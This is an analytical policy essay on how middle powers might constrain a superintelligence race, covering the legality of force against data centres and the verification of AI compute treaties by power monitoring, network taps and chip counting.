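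The plan could also fail if leaders in Washington or Beijing thought superintelligence was two to five years away, because they might accept enormous losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The designers acknowledge this and want governments to act early, while trade and diplomacy may still be enough. Late in the race, they think even complete economic isolation might fail. At that point, they would rely on economic measures to slow the superintelligence programmes down while middle powers prepared to use force.

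### Self-defence against a data centre

Under the UN Charter, states may not use force against one another without the Security Council's authorisation, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto authorisation, so to claim a right to use force, the coalition would have to argue that AI research is an armed attack, or close enough to one.

Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite the test that Daniel Webster set out as US secretary of state in 1841, that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that takes months, in a country that has threatened nobody, does not meet that test. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and said it was preventing a nuclear attack, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned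 the strike.

The designers argue that superintelligence differs from earlier weapons because the first state to build it could gain a permanent advantage, or everyone could die. If so, waiting for an attack would mean waiting until no defence was possible. This is a serious argument about necessity, but it still requires someone to know that a particular project is about to succeed, and experts disagree about how close any project is. The agreement also cannot make an attack lawful by itself. Its members may promise not to object to one another's attacks, but the country under attack has not agreed to this, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

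Other writers have debated similar threats between great powers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states should threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it endangers their survival. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war. China could plausibly disable an American data centre, but Canada or Indonesia could hardly expect to survive the response if they tried. A few middle powers have nuclear weapons, but an earlier paper by the coalition's designers calls the deterrence they could provide "exceedingly shaky", because a nuclear threat stays vague up to the point where acting on it would be suicidal.

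Other states could also turn the clause against the coalition. If nine or ten governments may declare a research programme equivalent to an armed attack, the United States may say the same of an unlicensed data centre in Brazil. Weak states gain more than strong ones from a strict ban on the use of force, and many in the Global South have defended it for that reason. Brazil's constitution commits the country to non-intervention and the peaceful settlement of disputes. India and Indonesia would probably also object to a text that legalises bombing a laboratory, and the coalition needs their populations to reach its threshold. The coalition could drop the clause and lose very little, since its members could realistically impose only economic penalties.

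## States without frontier labs as suppliers of verification

A coalition of middle powers would have few ways to find out whether a superpower had broken the coalition's rules. A state with no frontier developer might therefore gain authority by becoming good at checking compliance. Norway gained a little authority this way when it helped design an information barrier for British warheads. AI offers more opportunities, because engineers have yet to build most of the verification tools.

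### The case for Australia

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, which the Sydney think tank published on 28 September 2026, proposes that Australia specialise in verification. An inspector from a country with frontier labs is tempted to go easy on companies at home and to use visits to learn a rival's methods. Australia has no frontier lab to favour and no frontier programme that stolen secrets could improve. It also has experience from the nuclear test ban treaty, which it helped rescue and for which it hosts 21 monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

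Two Australian bodies already do related work. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office carries out the country's duties under nuclear and chemical treaties and researches new ways to verify compliance, but it has no remit for AI. The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, works with frontier labs and foreign institutes but has no mandate for verification. The Lowy Institute recommends that the two bodies plan a joint research programme and that the government support voluntary trials in data centres. Australia has 160 data centres and is developing 90 more, some of which could be built with monitoring equipment.

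The Lowy Institute concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, though it thinks Australia could still contribute to a multilateral inspectorate. This concession weakens the argument considerably, because Australia shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, and Chinese officials would assume that whatever an Australian inspector learned in Shenzhen could reach Washington. Having no frontier labs removes Australia's commercial conflict of interest but not its military one. The lack of labs also means that few Australians have managed a very large training run, and people with that experience would be the most likely to notice something odd during an inspection.

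### Brokers between rivals

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a more general theory. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, and companies and governments have reasons to keep what they do know secret. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and required disclosures, which gives influence to whoever runs them. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims, a technically capable state with ties to both could do it for them. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies three:

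- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, yet it depends on the United States for security. After Washington restricted chip equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep their Chinese factories supplied.
- Singapore works with each power on particular subjects. It published a framework for governing AI in 2019, which industry groups have used as a template, and it has a reputation for reliable audits.
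- India tries to change what the discussion is about. It used its G20 presidency in 2023 to move attention from security towards development and inclusion.

In these cases, states gained time, influence over standards and a say in the agenda, but no swing state checked what an American or Chinese developer was doing. South Korea's waivers also depended on American goodwill, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start and does not claim a full causal theory.

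Brokering and inspecting are also in tension. South Korea benefits from staying vague about which side it is on, but an inspector eventually has to say whether someone cheated. A government that has spent years avoiding that kind of choice may be a poor inspector even if both capitals welcome it.

### Finding and counting the chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that governments can count chips and restrict who gets them, which is much harder with data and algorithms. Satellite images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that smaller sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner, but the sites it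 located were all large and held only 15 percent of the total. A treaty would have to make governments declare the rest, and inspectors could then compare the serial numbers in the racks with the declaration. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them.

Undeclared sites might show up in electricity records. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) looks at clusters of 16 H100s, about the largest that the superintelligence draft would leave unregistered. Someone could link hundreds of these clusters over the internet to train one large model. With cooling, each cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly the same as 20 American homes. Very few businesses use power so steadily, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out.

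Electricity companies already do similar investigative work. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate. Each site used roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The provincial utility compared the power entering each line with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut theft by more than 80 percent.

A computing cluster that shares an electricity meter with a large factory is much harder to spot, so inspectors would have to visit in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency makes. If each inspector made two visits a week, the United States alone would need about 300 inspectors.

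### Reading the power supply

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is doing. The Lowy Institute suggests power monitoring and links to early results in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks.

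Training looks different because the chip's current drops briefly at regular intervals, when the chip stops to update the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp gave the recordings to a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. It distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

They then made another 680 recordings while trying to disguise training as ordinary use. A classifier that had learned from other disguises caught three of the four methods at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth method updated only a small set of added parameters and hid the updates among ordinary requests. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the drop in current. The disguises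 slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Chips also have built-in sensors, which Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. But the operator's own software reads those sensors and could report false numbers. A probe can belong to the inspector instead, though someone has to install it and probably guard it.

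A power meter for a whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the power pattern of training, in which thousands of chips work together and then pause about once a second to exchange results. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a full day, it also detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise. In small experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. However, the power readings came from a simulation, not a real data centre.

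*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests another approach on one chip. The inspector first records the chip doing permitted work, then uses a monitor to look for anything that differs. The monitor caught all 188 hidden bursts of training that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the method works reliably only if the first recording contains nothing but permitted work. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training, and nothing showed that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore need to control the site while they made the recording.

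The research is moving quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Some studies now give one, and Kimpson, who wrote or co-wrote two of them, works at the University of Melbourne. This supports the Lowy Institute's view that Australia can contribute.

### Network taps and repeated samples

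Power readings reveal the kind of work a chip is doing but not its content. For that, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines network taps with spot checks. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the superintelligence draft. The system would work like this:

1. A simple device on the cable between a group of servers and the outside world computes a "hash" of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the original can recompute it, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the original.
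2. The host and the inspector both store the hashes. Only the host keeps the traffic.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host must put the matching traffic into a sealed computer room on its own site, and fails the check if it cannot.
4. Inside the room, one computer belonging to each side repeats the work that the host says it did, such as running a particular model on a particular question.
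5. If both computers get the recorded answer, the inspector learns only that the sample passed.

The host does not know in advance which samples the inspector will choose, so to cheat it would have to falsify everything convincingly. The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the work, which keeps the cost down. Cankaya aims for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. Engineers could fit the devices to existing data centres.

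This is still a draft design, and other engineers are invited to find its mistakes. One unsolved problem is that a sample can fail for innocent reasons, such as a hardware fault, so the two sides would need to agree on how to tell such failures from deception. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in 2025 that governments could probably get around monitoring devices of this kind until researchers make substantial progress.

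### A data centre that both sides trust

Some checks require combining secrets from two parties. Suppose one government has a confidential set of questions about biological weapons, another has an unreleased model, and neither wants to hand over what it has. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have inspected. It would run an agreed program on the private data and release only the result. According to the paper, such a system is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

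Lawfare describes a small demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The parties inspected the code together, then ran it on data they did not want to show one another.

Existing chips can help with verification through "confidential computing", which seals off part of a chip while it works. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that the chip can also prove to outsiders that it is genuine and show which code is running in the sealed part. But inspectors who rely on that proof are trusting the chip's manufacturer.

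A third country could offer to host the data centre on neutral ground, but companies might refuse to send their models there for fear of theft. Cankaya's design avoids this problem by keeping all confidential data at the inspected party's own site. The third country would then supply people and equipment instead of a building.

| Method | What the host reveals | Readiness in late 2026 | Could a third state run it? |
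|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | What is visible from above | Works for large sites | Yes, without permission |
| Chip counts | Chip numbers, types and locations | Needs access more than new technology | Yes, if it can enter |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use and the kind of work | Tested on single chips; simulated for whole sites | Yes, if it can install and guard the meters |
| Network taps and repeated samples | Hashes and the result of each check | Draft design | Only with computers it can trust |
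| Jointly verified data centre | The answer to an agreed question | Small demonstrations | It could host or help run one |

The simplest methods are the closest to ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would suit third countries quite well, since a data centre that is off uses hardly any electricity and is easy to check. Staff interviews and whistleblower channels also need little new technology.

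### Checking a cap at one site

Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Brazilian inspectors have to check 90 days of activity at a data centre in Texas with 10,000 H100 chips. In this illustrative example, the chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical top speed during training.

1. The inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. This many chips could reach the cap in about 29 days, so the site is large enough to break the rule.
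2. The operator declares one training run of 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take 4.2 million chip-hours. It says that the chips spent the other 17.4 million chip-hours answering customers.
3. The inspectors work out how big a lie would matter. Another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would bring the run up to the cap. That would take 2.8 million chip-hours, or about a sixth of the time declared for customers.
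4. They search the power readings for periods that look like training. They can also use the readings to calculate the most hidden computation that could have taken place, an approach that *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) develops.
5. They choose random samples of the customer work and have the sealed room repeat them. If a sixth of the work were false, 18 samples would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one false one.

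A more efficient operator could hide the same training in less time. But even if the chips had run at their theoretical top speed, 45 samples would be enough. A small team could check that many, if repeating the run reliably exposed a false record. Inspectors would need about 300 samples to catch false records covering only 1 percent of the work.

The check gets harder when the operator is close to the limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log their chip-hours by type of work, and argue that strong audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that meant 6 percent of all chip-hours at the Texas site, the inspectors could be wrong by about 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They could clear a declared run of 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, but not one of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, because an error that large could hide a run over the limit.

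The operator could also spread the hidden training across many racks. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main training run used 90 percent of the computing power behind the meter. A run on a sixth of the chips would produce a much weaker power signal, so the inspectors would want meters on individual racks. Training that sent nothing out of its group of servers might leave little traffic for the network tap to record, which is one reason to combine the tap with power readings. None of these checks would show whether the company had continued training the same model at another site.

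Brazil's authority in this example depends less on the equipment than on who controls its use. If Brazil chooses the samples and reports to every member of the treaty, it decides part of what gets checked, and neither the United States nor China can suppress the result. Brazil would be only a contractor if a committee of those two countries chose the samples and received the results.

### When better checks make agreement harder

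Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes a loop:

1. A government fears that inspectors will learn more than they need, so it limits the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
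4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid.

Software that can find a hidden training run can also find secrets, so better analysis does not necessarily help. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a lab runs experiments or how quickly a country could put its chips to military use. The inspected government also has to worry about what future software will find in the stored data.

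Daley's third step comes from the history of nuclear test bans. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government was willing to accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) similarly finds that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

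A third state could ease the first step. The United States might give Brazil data that it would not give China, if it trusted Brazil to protect them. But Brazil could do almost nothing about the third step, because American senators and Chinese officials would still decide how much doubt to tolerate.

Daley's remedies give outsiders a better opportunity to contribute. He wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected country to be able to check what they collected. He also recommends joint tests, with disclosed funding and results repeated by independent teams, before governments settle on their negotiating positions. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban did this for two decades, but Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. A country with no frontier lab could run such tests without first persuading either rival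 to let it inspect anything.

### Spies, chips and direct inspection

An inspector's nationality matters less if the inspector sees very little. Under Cankaya's design, someone who stole the inspector's files would get hashes that are useless without the host's data. People who install and guard the equipment would still enter the building, and Cankaya suggests teams of mixed backgrounds who can watch one another. Inspectors from several countries without frontier labs would suit this job better than a team from Australia alone.

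Dependence on foreign chips is a harder problem. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing its chemical make-up, without altering the visible circuit. Cankaya therefore treats any digital device as untrustworthy unless the country relying on it made it, and wants each side to use computers it trusts and compare the results. By that standard, very few third states could trust their own equipment. Kenya would probably have to buy the computers for its half of the sealed room from American or Chinese suppliers. It could buy different machines from several suppliers and check that their results match, which would make sabotage harder but not impossible. Some simpler parts are easier to trust, such as a fibre-optic splitter, which is glass joined to glass and can be examined under a microscope.

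The United States and China may also decide that they do not need anyone else. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, explores how the two countries could verify shared commitments and develop the tools together. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Cankaya designed the network taps for two rivals that do not trust each other's hardware. If the design works, it removes one of the main reasons for having a neutral inspector.

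Third states would still have two claims to a role. Any real agreement would depend on the countries that host chips and cloud services, as Daley notes, and the rest of the world would need some reason to believe a finding that suited both Washington and Beijing. Neither claim depends on technical skill, and a state with skilled inspectors but no bargaining power could easily be limited to observing.

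### Ways in for poorer states

The field is still small enough for a few good engineers to make a difference. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended what it calls the first workshop on verifying AI treaties. In May 2026, a broader meeting on evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

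Most of the costs below are rough estimates. The cluster price comes from the superintelligence draft, and the laboratory figure is the budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute.

| Way in | What it would involve | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Study existing recordings | Reanalysing the power data that Gargiulo and Kulp have published | Staff time |
| Host a small test site | One advanced chip with a probe and recorder | Tens of thousands of US dollars |
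| Host a larger test site | A cluster of 16 H100s, plus power and staff | About $500,000 for the chips |
| Train inspectors | A short course for 60 people, at $3,000 each for travel and lodging | About $180,000 |
| Share a laboratory | Ten countries splitting a budget like Australia's | About A$750,000 a year each |

The cheapest options come first because work on them can start without any chips. A university in Nairobi, for example, could look for a disguise that defeats the published detectors, and a good result would interest both Washington and Beijing. A test site would then let local engineers make their own recordings using public models.

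Training can also be simple. In April 2026, about 60 arms control specialists, early-career researchers and students spent two days working with arms control data at an event run by a centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the event, examines how to measure the strength of verification in different treaties. A two-day course could show a ministry which of its staff were worth training further, though it would not be enough to produce an inspector.

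Some of those people may already work for the electricity company. Parshall notes that Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 cases of power theft between 2021 and 2025. Electricity theft is a serious problem in many poorer countries, so their engineers have practice finding hidden loads. They would need to learn about chips but would know the grid better than most AI researchers do.

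A shared laboratory would cost more and take longer. If ten countries paid equal shares, it could keep operating after losing any one funder, though A$750,000 a year is a lot for a small state with few AI specialists.

Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" and argue that nuclear and AI specialists need to talk to each other more. Poorer states could contribute experts. Brazilian and Argentine nuclear inspectors, for example, know how to count material in a building whose owner is hiding part of the machinery, which few AI researchers have ever had to do. An exchange would cost little more than salaries and flights, and the inspectors could return home knowing how a data centre works.
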